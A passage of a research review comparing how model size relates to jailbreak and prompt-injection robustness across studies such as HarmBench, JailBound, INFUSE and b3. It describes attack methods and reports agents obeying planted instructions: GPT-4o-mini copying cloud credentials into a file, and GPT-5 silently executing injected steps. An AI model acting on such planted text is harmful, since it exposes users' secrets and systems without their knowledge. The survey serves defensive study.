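The results differed when models were trained only on a weak attack, random tokens, and tested against a stronger one, GCG. GCG's success rate against the small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, but the large models gained little. In Canale's reanalysis, this training never reduced GCG's success rate to 10% for any Pythia model. The lowest rates were between 15% and 35%, depending on the task.

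Size helped most when the researchers moved the attack string from the end of the text, where it had always been during training. When they inserted it 90% of the way through, the larger Pythia models kept most of their resistance on Spam, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. This is the study's clearest sign that larger models learn something more general from the same training.

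Training against attack strings at the end of a text did not reliably protect models of any size when the string came at the beginning. Howe and colleagues ran this test only once per model because it takes a lot of compute, but the failure matters for anyone whose model reads web pages, since a page's author can put an attack anywhere in it.

### Which side gains more from extra compute

Both sides can spend more, so Howe and colleagues compared what each gets for its money. They plotted the compute D that a developer spends on adversarial training against the compute A that an attacker then needs to reach a 2% success rate on a single input. For a given model size, the points roughly follow

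A ∝ D^s

On a plot with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line of slope s. If s is 1, doubling the defence compute doubles the compute the attacker needs, and neither side gains. At every model size studied, s was below 1, so the attacker gains when both sides double their compute. If s were 0.5, for example, doubling the defence compute would multiply the compute the attacker needs by only 2^0.5, or about 1.41, and the defender would have to use four times as much compute to double it.

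The slope doesn't account for how often each side has to use compute. A developer runs adversarial training once per model, whereas A is the compute needed to attack one input. The defender can therefore fall further behind with each doubling and still make attacks take more compute than most attackers will use.

Howe and colleagues think that very large models might reverse the attacker's advantage, because a larger model that has received the same amount of adversarial training takes more compute to attack. If the compute needed for an attack (A) depends on the compute used for defence (D) as A = c × D^s, where c rises with model size, then attacking takes more compute than defending as long as D is below c^(1/(1 − s)). With s = 0.5, that limit is c², so doubling c lets the defender use four times as much compute before reaching it. If c keeps rising, the defender could eventually stay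 ahead at any realistic level of compute.

This projection is a long extrapolation from classifiers of at most 12B parameters facing the same attack they trained on. The slope was worse for the defender when the attack string's position changed. A better attack could shift the lines back in the attacker's favour, while adversarial training methods that need less compute, which Howe and colleagues did not test, could favour the defender. The projection also assumes that developers increase adversarial training along with size, so it does not apply to a 32B model that has had none.

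### When the attacker is also a language model

GCG takes more compute against a larger target because it has to run the target many times. Writing persuasive prompts depends more on skill, which language models can now supply. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had models jailbreak one another in more than 600 pairings, with 22 models as attackers and 29 as targets.

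Chat models usually refuse to help with an attack, so Panfilov and colleagues first fine-tuned the attacker models on about 1,500 harmful examples to remove their refusals. This was easier with larger models. The attackers then used four methods, including PAIR and Crescendo, which steers a conversation towards a harmful request over several turns. They made about 25 attempts at each of 50 requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. For each pairing of attacker and target, the researchers used the result from the most successful method.

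They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. The success rate of attacks rose almost linearly with the attacker's score. Targets with higher scores were generally harder to break, and the success rate fell sharply once the target outscored the strongest attacker. Four early Llama models were much more resistant than expected from their scores.

For each target, the researchers fitted a curve to the gap between the two scores. They converted scores and success rates with the logit function, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 1. The model is

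logit(ASR) = k × (logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)) + b

where k sets how quickly success changes with the gap, and b sets how vulnerable the target is to an attacker of equal capability. For Qwen2.5 32B, k is 2.30 and b is 2.98. Its own score is 0.56, and the strongest attacker, an unlocked Qwen2.5 72B, scores 0.62. Their logits are 0.24 and 0.49, a gap of 0.25. The formula gives 2.30 × 0.25 + 2.98 = 3.55, which converts back to an ASR of 97%.

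The same calculation for other targets, using the published fits, gives these predictions:

| Target | Attacker: Qwen2.5 1.5B (score 0.31) | Attacker: Qwen2.5 7B (0.46) | Attacker: Qwen2.5 72B (0.62) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82% | 95% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 59% | 78% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64% | 89% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 47% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40% | 66% | 85% |

Within a family, larger models are not reliably harder to jailbreak. Qwen2.5 32B resists jailbreaks better than the 7B but worse than the 14B, and Llama 3.1 70B is easier to jailbreak than the 8B for all three attackers. Smaller models may look safer partly because they give poorer answers to harmful requests, which the judge doesn't count as successful jailbreaks. The general finding that more capable targets resist better comes from comparisons across families, including closed models with their own safety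 training, so it is weak evidence about the effect of adding parameters alone.

Training explains more of the spread. Against an attacker of equal capability, the fits predict an ASR of 94% for Qwen2.5 7B, 39% for Llama 3.1 8B and 14% for Llama 3 8B, although the three models are nearly the same size and have similar exam scores. Panfilov and colleagues note that Llama 3 8B seems to have had adversarial training, and that later Llama releases lost the unusual resistance of the early ones. A newer version of a model can therefore be easier to jailbreak than the version it replaces.

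The exam score is only a rough measure of skill at attacking. Attackers' success correlated more closely with their scores in social sciences such as psychology than with those in science and engineering, which suggests that persuasion matters. A weak model trained specifically to write jailbreaks might also do better than the curve predicts, although existing models of this kind often fail against newer targets.

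Panfilov and colleagues use the curve to forecast that people, whose abilities stay roughly fixed, will find it harder to jailbreak models as the models improve. For an owner who keeps running the same downloaded file, the curve implies that jailbreaks will get easier, because the target stays fixed while the attackers improve. Replacing Qwen2.5 7B with the 32B version lowers the predicted ASR from 82% to 64% against the weakest attacker in the table, but only from 99% to 97% against the strongest. Epoch AI's figures for models that fit on a gaming card suggest that attackers don't need expensive hardware to keep improving.

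The provider of a hosted model can retrain it or add filters without the customer doing anything, but someone who runs a model locally has to replace it or add the filters themselves.

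## Jailbreak tests across sizes of the same model

Classifier errors are easy to count, but people who run models locally mostly use chat models, which need to refuse some requests. Researchers have tested jailbreaks on chat models of different sizes since at least 2022, and their results conflict.

Ganguli and colleagues built models with 2.7B, 13B and 52B parameters, each in four versions with different safety measures, and hired people to attack them. Only the version trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback became harder to attack as it grew. In this method, people's ratings of a model's replies steer its training. Size made no clear difference for the other versions, including a plain model with no safety training.

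In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) ran 18 automated attack methods against 33 models and defences. They found no link between size and robustness within six model families ranging from 7B to 70B, and argued that training data and methods matter more.

### A steep fall from small models to large ones

The best recent evidence that larger models are more secure comes from Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* Pal sent 400 harmful requests to each of twelve models, first on their own and then inside published jailbreak templates, some of which users had shared online. The table shows results for nine of the models.

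| Model | ASR, plain requests | ASR, requests in templates | Templates multiply the odds by | Template ASR minus incoherent replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 11.8% | 70.8% | 18.1 | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.8% | 51.2% | 10.9 | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.8% | 12.6% | 7.9 | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.0% | 65.6% | 10.0 | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.6% | 53.8% | 9.8 | 36.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.4% | 17.4% | 6.0 | 15.3% |
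| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 4.8% | 25.4% | 6.8 | 16.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B (47B, about 13B active) | 6.0% | 41.0% | 10.9 | 35.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671B mixture-of-experts) | 1.8% | 12.0% | 7.4 | 11.2% |

Templates raised the ASR by 42 points for Qwen2.5 7B and by only 11 for the 72B, which makes it look as if templates exploit a special weakness of small models. But the two models started from different levels. Pal therefore compares the odds of success, using the shift

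s = logit(ASR with templates) − logit(ASR without)

with the same logit function that Panfilov and colleagues used. For the 7B model, the odds rise from 0.096 to 1.05, a factor of 10.9, so s is ln 10.9, or 2.39. For the 72B they rise from 0.018 to 0.144, a factor of 7.9, and s is 2.06. All twelve models fall between 1.7 and 2.9. Small models average slightly more than large ones, but that difference almost disappears if the judge wrongly counts even 1% of failed attacks as successes. Templates thus weaken models of every size by a similar factor, and small models do badly against them mainly because they already comply with more plain requests.

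Two models break the pattern. Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8B parameters, had about half the ASR of Qwen2.5 7B. Mixtral, with 47B, had an ASR closer to that of the 7B model than to that of either dense model above 70B. Mixtral uses only about 13B parameters per token, so it fits the trend better if size is measured by active parameters. It is also the oldest of the twelve models, which could explain the result just as well.

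The models in this comparison also differ in more than size. Pal ran the models below 8B locally at 4 bits per weight and reached the larger ones through hosted services, which used their own randomness settings. The Llama series also mixes two generations. Comparing only the local models avoids most of these problems, but the evidence that size improves security is weaker among them. Qwen2.5 0.5B gave an incoherent reply, neither a clear refusal nor clear compliance, to 31% of the template prompts, and the 7B did so for 12%. If the judge counted all of those replies as successful attacks, the true success rates are 39.7% for the 0.5B and 38.9% for the 7B. This correction is deliberately harsh, but it shows that the apparent gain in security from 0.5B to 7B could come mostly from more coherent writing.

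The fall in ASR from 7B to 72B remains after the correction, but the 7B ran locally and the 72B was hosted. Another of Pal's experiments gives a rough check on the effect of hosting. Pal ran Qwen2.5 7B through a hosted service from five cities to test whether the apparent location of a request matters, and detected no effect. The model's ASR averaged 47.6%, compared with 51.2% locally. The location test used only one of the two template collections, but DeepSeek-V3, which was hosted both times, scored about 12% in each test, so the change of prompts probably mattered little. Hosting therefore seems to account for only a few points of the 39-point gap. Differences in safety training between the two sizes could account for much of the rest.

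### Families in which larger models did worse

*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) used newly generated test prompts so that models could not have seen them in training. About half of the 1,768 safety prompts draw on recorded AI incidents, and the rest are reworded variants with the same harmful intent. Gemma 3 gave unsafe replies to 6.2% of prompts at 1B, 8.6% at 4B, 15.6% at 12B and 14.5% at 27B. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest rate of any model tested, at 48.3%, and the 8B Llama's rate was about 15% lower. Size made almost no difference in Qwen3.5, where rates were between 0.9% and 1.4% from 4B to 122B.

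Deniz and colleagues read some of the Gemma 3 replies and found that the 27B model often wrote an ethical disclaimer and then answered in full. When asked how to manipulate a colleague into taking the blame for a mistake, it gave a strong warning followed by ready-made scripts, while the 1B model refused. Some of the 1B model's other replies were safe because they were unhelpful. When asked for ways around a forum's moderators, it gave useless general advice on phrasing, whereas the 27B model listed techniques. Weak agents can similarly appear secure because they can't finish an attacker's task.

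Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, tested DeepSeek's distilled models, which are smaller Qwen and Llama models trained on text written by its large R1 model. GCG, the gradient-based attack that Howe and colleagues also used, succeeded on 33% of harmful requests at 1.5B and 55% at 32B, though the rise was uneven, with a dip to 36% at 14B. Ehghaghi and colleagues found the opposite for Qwen's own chat models, where GCG became less effective between 0.5B and 7B.

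These distilled models had weak refusals even without an attack. Plain requests succeeded 34% of the time at 1.5B and 40% to 42% at the larger sizes, so GCG was no more effective than a plain request against the smallest model. Two columns in the paper's results are labelled as different attacks but have identical figures for every model, apparently because of a copying error.

*JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which covers 46 models, found a third pattern. Middle sizes were the weakest against attacks tuned to each target: 14B in Qwen2.5, 9B in Qwen3.5 and 12B in Gemma 3. To create the attacks, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 14B to write jailbreak prompts for chosen combinations of harm, subject and technique. They then used a model's gradients to adjust the numerical representation of each prompt so that a compliant answer became more likely and a refusal less likely, and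 converted the result back into text. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that capability affects both how well a model understands a complicated attack and how well it infers malicious intent. A middle-sized model might understand the attack but fail to infer the intent.

Both benchmarks include Gemma 3, so they can be compared directly. *JailBound* uses two versions of its search, one for the strongest attacks and one for prompts near the boundary between refusal and compliance. Its tuned and transferred rates here and below are averages of the two.

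| Test of Gemma 3 | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSP-Bench prompts | 6.2% | 8.6% | 15.6% | 14.5% |
| JailBound, prompts before tuning | 6.4% | 16.8% | 22.4% | 12.2% |
| JailBound, attacks tuned to the target | 17.8% | 38.4% | 57.8% | 29.8% |
| JailBound, attacks tuned on Qwen2.5 14B | 33.1% | 32.4% | 43.1% | 38.6% |

The 12B model is the weakest in every row, even though the prompts and judges differ, so its weakness is probably real. It may still be specific to how Google trained that model.

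### How the results can all be right

The studies cover different size ranges. Much of Pal's trend comes from models of 3B or less, which often write incoherent replies, while HarmBench's families start at 7B. Pal tested no dense models between 7B and 70B. A family could therefore improve greatly from 0.5B to 72B and still show little change across the sizes most people run.

The number of attempts also matters. When Ehghaghi and colleagues allowed ten attempts, templates worked almost as often on Qwen2.5 7B as on the 0.5B. Pal gave each request one template and found a 20-point gap between the two sizes. These findings are compatible because, if each attempt succeeded independently at Pal's rates, at least one of ten would succeed more than 99.9% of the time at both sizes, and 74% of the time against the 72B. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figures would be lower, but repeated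 attempts still shrink the larger model's advantage.

Different attacks also reveal different weaknesses. Qwen3.5 9B gave unsafe replies to only 1.3% of SSP-Bench's prompts, but the stronger of JailBound's two searches succeeded against it 71.6% of the time. Models of different sizes in the same family can look equally safe on a fixed list of prompts and still differ widely when an attacker searches for weaknesses.

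Post-training may explain why size helps in some families and not in others. In Ganguli's experiment, only the models trained on human feedback improved with size. Howe and colleagues also credited safety training for the trend they saw on StrongREJECT. The DeepSeek distillations had little such training, which could be why size didn't help them. Gemma 3 doesn't fit this explanation, because Google gave it safety training and its 12B model was still less resistant to jailbreaks than its 1B.

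### How much models differ by chance

Each size in a family is a separate training run, and training involves randomness. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured the effect of this randomness. They used 1B models pretrained on 25 datasets, with three runs per dataset that differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. They then safety-trained two copies of each model on the same examples in different orders. This produced 150 models, and they collected 20 replies from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

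For each pair of models, the researchers correlated how often each prompt worked on one model with how often it worked on the other. Two copies of one pretrained model, given safety training separately, were vulnerable to almost the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. Models from different pretraining runs on the same data correlated at 0.811, only slightly higher than the 0.779 for models pretrained on different data.

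The overall success rate also varied. One model's rate, used as an estimate of the average for its dataset, had a standard error of 3.44 percentage points. The difference between two models' rates therefore has a standard error of √2 × 3.44, or about 4.9 points, so chance can produce gaps of up to about 9.5 points at the usual 95% level. Few studies of model size test more than one training run per size, because developers rarely release more than one.

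This yardstick is only approximate for the models people run at home. The largest models Chang and colleagues tested had 1B parameters, and nobody has repeated the experiment at 7B or 32B. Attacks on the models they tested succeeded 53% of the time on average, according to the judge, and chance differences are probably smaller, in percentage points, for models with rates near zero. The yardstick fits the DeepSeek distillations best, because their rates are in a similar range. The 22-point rise in GCG's success rate on those models between 1.5B and 32B is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 7-point dip between 7B and 14B could be.

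Chance also affects which attack looks best. Chang and colleagues ranked 91 jailbreak templates on each model. When they compared pairs of models from different pretraining runs on the same data, both models had the same top template in only 27% of pairs. When one template led another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order reversed on the other model about a quarter of the time. So even if size had no effect, a study that uses a single template could find a 32B model weaker or stronger than a 7B model, depending on the template.

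### Errors by the judge

Most of these studies also use a language model as the judge. Chang and colleagues compared their judge's labels with human ones and found that the judge often missed refusals. Correcting for this lowered the average success rate from 52.8% to 27.8%.

In Pal's study, the judge's reliability varied with model size. One person checked about 80 replies from each model, and Pal measured that person's agreement with the judge by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.91 for Qwen2.5 72B and 0.71 for the 0.5B version. Across the twelve models, kappa had a correlation of −0.96 with ASR, so the judge was least reliable on the small models that looked most vulnerable. Kappa does not show whether the judge overstated or understated their ASR.

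Deniz and colleagues scored the same replies with two judges. The average share of safe replies was 75% according to one and 96% according to the other, partly because the second judge has no category for some of the harms tested. The judges differed by less than 2 points on Qwen3.5 9B but by 62 points on Gemma 3 27B, whose safe rates were 13.5% and 75.5%. Both judges still ranked the models in nearly the same order, so the rankings seem more trustworthy than the size of the differences between models' scores.

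The Gemma 3 figures need extra caution. The first judge's figure was 13.5% in that comparison but 85.5% in the benchmark's main results. The percentages for individual kinds of harm also imply that the researchers tested Gemma 3 on a different number of prompts from the other models. The trend within Gemma 3 is safer to use than comparisons with other families, and JailBound found a similar trend, which gives some reassurance.

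Mazeika and colleagues found that the maximum reply length could change the ASR by up to 30% under the simple keyword-based scoring common in earlier work. They fixed the limit at 512 tokens, but Pal did not use the same generation settings for hosted and local models.

### From 7B to 32B

JailBound has the widest set of comparisons for the sizes most people can run. The table shows five families with models near both ends of the size range, or as close as the family allows. The last column covers attacks that the researchers prepared on Qwen2.5 14B and then used unchanged on other models.

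| Family and sizes | Prompts before tuning | Attacks tuned to the target | Attacks tuned on Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B to 32B | 18.8% to 9.5% | 50.6% to 20.1% | 41.9% to 56.5% |
| Qwen3.5, 9B to 27B | 35.4% to 15.8% | 63.4% to 37.9% | 60.6% to 52.3% |
| Gemma 3, 12B to 27B | 22.4% to 12.2% | 57.8% to 29.8% | 43.1% to 38.6% |
| Yi, 6B to 34B | 33.8% to 18.5% | 57.8% to 40.0% | 56.3% to 41.8% |
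| Vicuna, 7B to 33B | 39.6% to 42.8% | 46.8% to 55.8% | 64.8% to 58.7% |

In four of the five families, the larger model resisted both the untuned prompts and the tuned attacks considerably better. The exception was Vicuna, whose developers trained it on conversations shared by users, without dedicated safety training. This fits the idea that size improves resistance mainly in models that have had safety training.

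The gains are much smaller against attacks prepared on another model. Qwen2.5 32B did worse than the 7B, and the improvements in Qwen3.5, Gemma 3 and Vicuna were all under 9 points. One possible reason is that the search ran for the same number of steps on every target, which was too few to find good attacks on some models. The results for OpenChat's 7B and 8B models are consistent with this explanation. Tuned attacks succeeded 68% of the time on the 7B and 25% on the newer 8B, but attacks prepared on another model worked slightly better on the 8B. A low success rate for tuned attacks may therefore mean that the search failed, and an attacker can search on a different model instead.

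Some of JailBound's other results raise doubts about what its scores measure. Dolphin 2.9, a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose developer removed refusals from its training data, scored as harder to attack than the original, at 34% compared with 54%. The benchmark also lists a 9B Gemma 3, a size Google did not release. These problems are reasons to have less confidence in the comparisons above, even though those comparisons don't use either model.

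The DeepSeek distillations show no benefit from size over the same range. Excluding the duplicated column, Wu, Li and colleagues tested ten attacks, eight of which succeeded more often at 32B than at 7B. Most of the changes were under 6 percentage points and could easily be chance. The exceptions were GCG, which rose from 43% to 55%, and an attack that feeds the model imitations of its own reasoning, which rose from 44% to 52%. Plain requests succeeded about 40% of the time at both sizes.

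The studies also disagree about Qwen2.5 14B. Panfilov and colleagues found it harder to jailbreak than the 7B or the 32B, while JailBound found it the easiest in the family. The model that writes JailBound's attacks is a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 14B, which may have given it an advantage against that model.

Differences between model families are often larger than any of these differences between sizes. On SSP-Bench, Qwen3.5 gave unsafe replies to 1.3% of prompts at 9B and 0.9% at 27B. Gemma 4 31B gave unsafe replies to 20%, about 15 times the rate of Qwen3.5 9B. Part of Qwen3.5's advantage comes from refusing more requests in general. Across its sizes, it refused between 16% and 21% of harmless questions that sounded risky, compared with 2% for Gemma 4 31B.

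## Prompt-injection benchmarks on agents, from 3B models to hosted ones

A model that refuses harmful requests may still obey an instruction hidden in a file, so resistance to injection needs its own tests. One of the earliest to compare model sizes was a task in the Inverse Scaling Prize. It gave the model several sentences, each followed by an exact copy or a copy in capitals, and then a sentence containing a command, which the model had to copy without obeying. The contest's paper, *Inverse Scaling* (2023), reports that the smallest models could not do the copying. Models succeeded once their training had used about 10^21 arithmetic operations, but beyond that point larger models did worse. Training is usually estimated to take six operations per parameter per token, so a 550M model trained on 300 billion tokens reaches about 10^21, and the models people now run locally are well past it.

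The task's metric was the loss, which is high when a model gives the right answer a low probability. The result shows that the correct copy became less likely as models grew, but not how often they would have obeyed the command. The trend may not continue at larger sizes. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested Google's PaLM models, which had up to 540B parameters and about five times the training compute of the contest's models. Scores on some of the contest's tasks fell with size and then rose again, though the paper left the injection task out of its average. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) gave nine of the tasks to Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3, and found that longer reasoning mostly left scores unchanged or improved them. None of these tests used an agent with tools, and in 2023 developers had barely begun to train models to resist injection.

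### Agents that run shell commands

*INFUSE*, from October 2026, tests models in a more realistic setting. The model works on 40 tasks, such as fixing bugs, organising files and deploying software, in a sandbox where it can run one shell command per turn. The researchers wrote 56 attacks, with goals such as stealing credentials, giving an account administrator rights or installing a malicious package, and hid each one in something the model might read, such as a file or a command's output.

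In one run, GPT-4o-mini was asked to remove weak cryptography from a project. The output of its first command included a fake notice that a security audit required checking some cloud credentials. The model read the credentials, copied them into a project file and then went back to the cryptography.

The researchers tested 19 models without defences, in a total of 26,220 attacked runs. The table pairs models from the same developer, with the smaller or cheaper one first.

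| Models | ASR, language model judge | ASR, automatic check | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B to Llama 3.1 8B | 29.9% to 22.0% | 16.2% to 13.9% | 17.5% to 45.0% |
| Gemma 3, 12B to 27B | 18.7% to 13.8% | 11.8% to 9.8% | 62.5% to 72.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B to 32B | 20.9% to 25.7% | 14.6% to 18.4% | 72.5% to 67.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to Flash | 17.6% to 23.2% | 15.3% to 18.5% | 67.5% to 60.0% |
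| GPT-5 Nano to GPT-5 | 8.4% to 26.3% | 5.6% to 25.8% | 65.0% to 92.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | 8.4% to 3.2% | 8.6% to 11.4% | 75.0% to 62.5% |

The larger model did better in the Llama and Gemma pairs and worse in the Qwen2.5, Gemini and GPT-5 pairs. Llama did not keep improving above 8B. On a separate set of 400 task-attack combinations, Llama 3.1 8B had an ASR of 25.8% and Llama 3.3 70B had 29.6%, with overlapping margins of error. Qwen3 4B, which is newer than either Qwen2.5 model, had an ASR of 10.4%, though it had fewer than half as many runs as the 14B.

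GPT-5 often treated the planted instructions as prerequisites for the user's task and carried out both. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so a user who looked only at the finished work would usually have seen nothing wrong.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest ASR in the benchmark according to the judge, but the researchers warn against reading this as robustness because a cost limit cut its runs short. The automatic check, which looks for traces such as a changed file or a suspicious network request, ranks it below Haiku 4.5. However, this check sometimes counts actions that the agent would have taken anyway. The two Claude models therefore can't be reliably compared on either measure.

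### How certain the Gemma and Qwen results are

Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 are the most useful pairs for someone choosing a local model, because in each case both sizes belong to one release. Gemma 3 12B gave way in 18.7% of 1,977 runs and the 27B in 13.8% of 1,622, a gap of 4.9 percentage points. If every run were an independent trial, the standard error of the gap would be

√(0.187 × 0.813 / 1,977 + 0.138 × 0.862 / 1,622) ≈ 0.012

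or about 1.2 points. The 95% interval would then run from 2.5 to 7.3 points, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. But the same calculation for Qwen2.5 gives a rise of 4.8 points with a standard error of 1.4, so the evidence that size hurts in Qwen2.5 looks almost as strong as the evidence that it helps in Gemma 3.

Both standard errors are too small, because the runs reuse the same 40 tasks and 56 attacks. Averaged over models, attacks succeeded in 4.6% of runs on an image-processing task but 51.6% on a technical-writing task. Differences in difficulty that affect both Gemma models equally mostly cancel out when one rate is subtracted from the other, but differences specific to one model on one task do not. For example, if the 12B model tends to open a poisoned file early in a certain task and the 27B never opens it, most runs of that task will be affected, so 45 runs may add little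 more information than a handful would.

A standard correction multiplies the variance by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of runs per task, about 45 here, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task after removing what the two models share. If ρ is 0.05, the variance rises 3.2 times, the standard error becomes 2.2 points, and the interval widens to between 0.6 and 9.2 points. At a ρ of about 0.07 it reaches zero. Reusing the same attacks across tasks adds a similar correlation. The researchers have released the individual runs, so anyone could estimate ρ. Each size is also a single training run, and Chang and colleagues found that chance differences between training runs can shift jailbreak rates by several points.

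Missing runs also complicate the comparison. The 12B model has 355 more runs than the 27B, so the two did not face exactly the same combinations. On average, attacks succeeded about twice as often on the first 20 tasks as on the other 20 (24% against 12%), so a model that skipped more runs in one half than in the other would get a different score even if it were equally secure.

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, also made errors. In a sample of runs that people checked, it missed 24 of the 60 in which the agent had followed the injection, so the true rates may be higher for most models. A panel of three judges agreed with people much better, but GPT-4o-mini alone labeled the full set of runs.

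Even if the Gemma gap is real, it gives limited protection. If an agent reads ten poisoned files and each attack succeeds independently at the measured rate, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87% for the 12B model and 77% for the 27B. In *INFUSE*'s defence tests, a stricter prompt lowered the ASR by far more than the Gemma gap.

The program that connects the model to its tools also matters. The researchers repeated successful attacks on the same models inside Claude Code and Codex CLI, two widely used coding agents, and only 102 of 456 (22%) worked again. Some of that drop is probably due to selection, since an attack chosen because it worked once may fail on a second try in any program. The share that worked again ranged from 9% for GPT-5 Nano to 36% for Gemini 3 Flash, so models may rank differently in another agent.

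### Testing a single step

Bazinska and colleagues, from the security company Lakera and the UK AI Security Institute among others, built the b3 benchmark to compare models without running whole agents. It uses "threat snapshots", each of which freezes an agent at one step and fixes everything the model can read, where the attacker's text goes, and how the reply is scored. In one snapshot, a travel planner has just fetched several web pages, one of them hostile, and the score depends on whether its itinerary includes a phishing link. In another, a legal assistant has retrieved a poisoned court filing, and the attacker wants it to email protected witness details to an outside address.

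The benchmark has ten applications, each in three versions: one with a basic system prompt, one with a more demanding prompt and usually more text to read, and one in which the same model also checks for attacks. In six applications, the attack comes through outside content. In the other four, the user is the attacker, so the overall score covers more than indirect injection.

To get strong attacks, Bazinska and colleagues turned the snapshots into an online game. They recruited 947 people, who played against seven hosted models and produced 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded. The researchers replayed the successful attacks on all seven models and kept the seven best for each version of each application, 210 in all. The chosen attacks scored an average of 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.18 for the weaker attacks that the researchers released to the public.

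Each of the 30 versions then received each of the 21 attacks chosen for its application five times, which makes 30 × 21 × 5 = 3,150 replies per model. A model's vulnerability is its average score, and lower is better. Bazinska and colleagues tested 34 models, some both with and without reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before answering).

Without reasoning, larger versions were not significantly more secure than their smaller siblings and were sometimes less secure. With reasoning, size brought modest gains:

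| Family, with reasoning | Vulnerability, from smallest to largest |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano, Mini and full | 0.38, 0.31, 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Flash and Pro | 0.53, 0.50, 0.36 |
| gpt-oss 20B and 120B | 0.45, 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | 0.25, 0.31 |

Reasoning made most models more secure. The exceptions were the smallest, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which became more vulnerable. Bazinska and colleagues suggest that a model has to reach a certain size before reasoning helps its security.

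The benchmark's finding about size has a gap that matters for local models. The developers of GPT-5, Gemini and Claude don't publish parameter counts, so only the size order of their models is known. The two open-weight families in the comparison, gpt-oss and Llama 4, both use mixture-of-experts designs, and the models within each family differ little or not at all in active parameters. The gpt-oss models activate 3.6B and 5.1B parameters per token, and both Llama 4 models activate 17B. The benchmark did not compare a dense family at several sizes, such as Gemma 3 at 12B and 27B.

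The most secure models in b3 all had closed weights, though their scores also reflect any safeguards the provider runs around them. The best open-weight model, Kimi K2 Thinking, scored 0.34, better than GPT-5.1 without reasoning, but it has about a trillion parameters, far too many for a home machine. Among models small enough to run on one gaming card, gpt-oss 20B scored 0.45 and Qwen3 32B scored 0.59, so the larger model was considerably more vulnerable.

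Bazinska and colleagues tested how much the ranking depends on their choice of attacks and applications. The ranking stayed the same when they dropped attacks that players had developed against the model being tested. When they moved the attacks to ten new applications, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.75 with the original. The strength of the attacks affected the ranking more than the choice of applications did.

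### How size and capability come apart

Capability predicted security in b3 better than size did. Models that scored higher on an index of agent skills were generally harder to attack, which Bazinska and colleagues attribute to better understanding of context and less confusion between the system's instructions and outside text. But the two most capable models, GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, ranked only 8th and 14th for security. The most secure was Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic sells as a smaller, cheaper model than Sonnet 4.5.

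Capability can differ from size in this way because it also depends on training data, post-training and reasoning. A developer who improves a new generation of models will often also train it against injection, and may apply that training to every size. Capability and security would then rise together from one generation to the next, even if models of different sizes within a generation were about equally secure. This would fit b3's results, but the benchmark can't show whether capability causes the security or only accompanies better training.

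More capability can also expose an agent to more attacks. GPT-5 was more secure than GPT-5 Nano in b3 but had three times GPT-5 Nano's ASR in *INFUSE*. In b3, the attacker's text is already in the model's context, and the model replies once. An attack in *INFUSE* succeeds only if the agent gets far enough into its task to reach the poisoned text and then acts on it. GPT-5 Nano completed 65% of ordinary tasks and GPT-5 completed 92.5%, so the smaller model may have reached fewer of the attacks or executed fewer of the injected instructions it tried to follow.

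*INFUSE* offers some evidence on this explanation. Its ASR correlated at about 0.50 with the average length of a model's runs on clean tasks, but only at −0.28 with scores on the MMLU-Pro exam. The exam comparison covered 16 models, so the data are consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.68 to 0.25. The link with run length disappeared in comparisons between runs of the same model, so longer runs may not be the cause. Neither calculation included GPT-5.

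### Flight notices, web pages and robots

*Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment* found no trend by size among its seven open-weight models. But each model's attack success rate comes from only about 140 attempts, so a difference between two models would have to be about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant, and the study could have missed a moderate effect of size. The study also lists Llama 4 Scout by its active parameters (17B) but gpt-oss by its total parameters (120B).

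The size test had no matched control, meaning a copy of each prompt with the attack removed. In another part of the study, which had one, judges classed 55.9% of Qwen3 32B's answers and 53.2% of gpt-oss 20B's as compromised on attacked prompts, so the models looked about equally vulnerable. On the clean copies, the rates were 4.3% and 12.7%, which means the attack added 51.6 points for Qwen3 and only 40.5 for gpt-oss. If small models make more mistakes without an attack, the raw rates in the size test could hide a trend in the same way.

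The same study compared local and hosted models on 40 real notices. Each notice has a free-text field and coded fields that state, for example, that a runway is closed. The attacks left the codes unchanged and added a false claim to the free text in the style of a genuine notice, such as that the runway had reopened early. Each model faced 80 attacks. The table shows how often each model rated the danger lower than the codes required, and how often it passed the false claim on to the crew.

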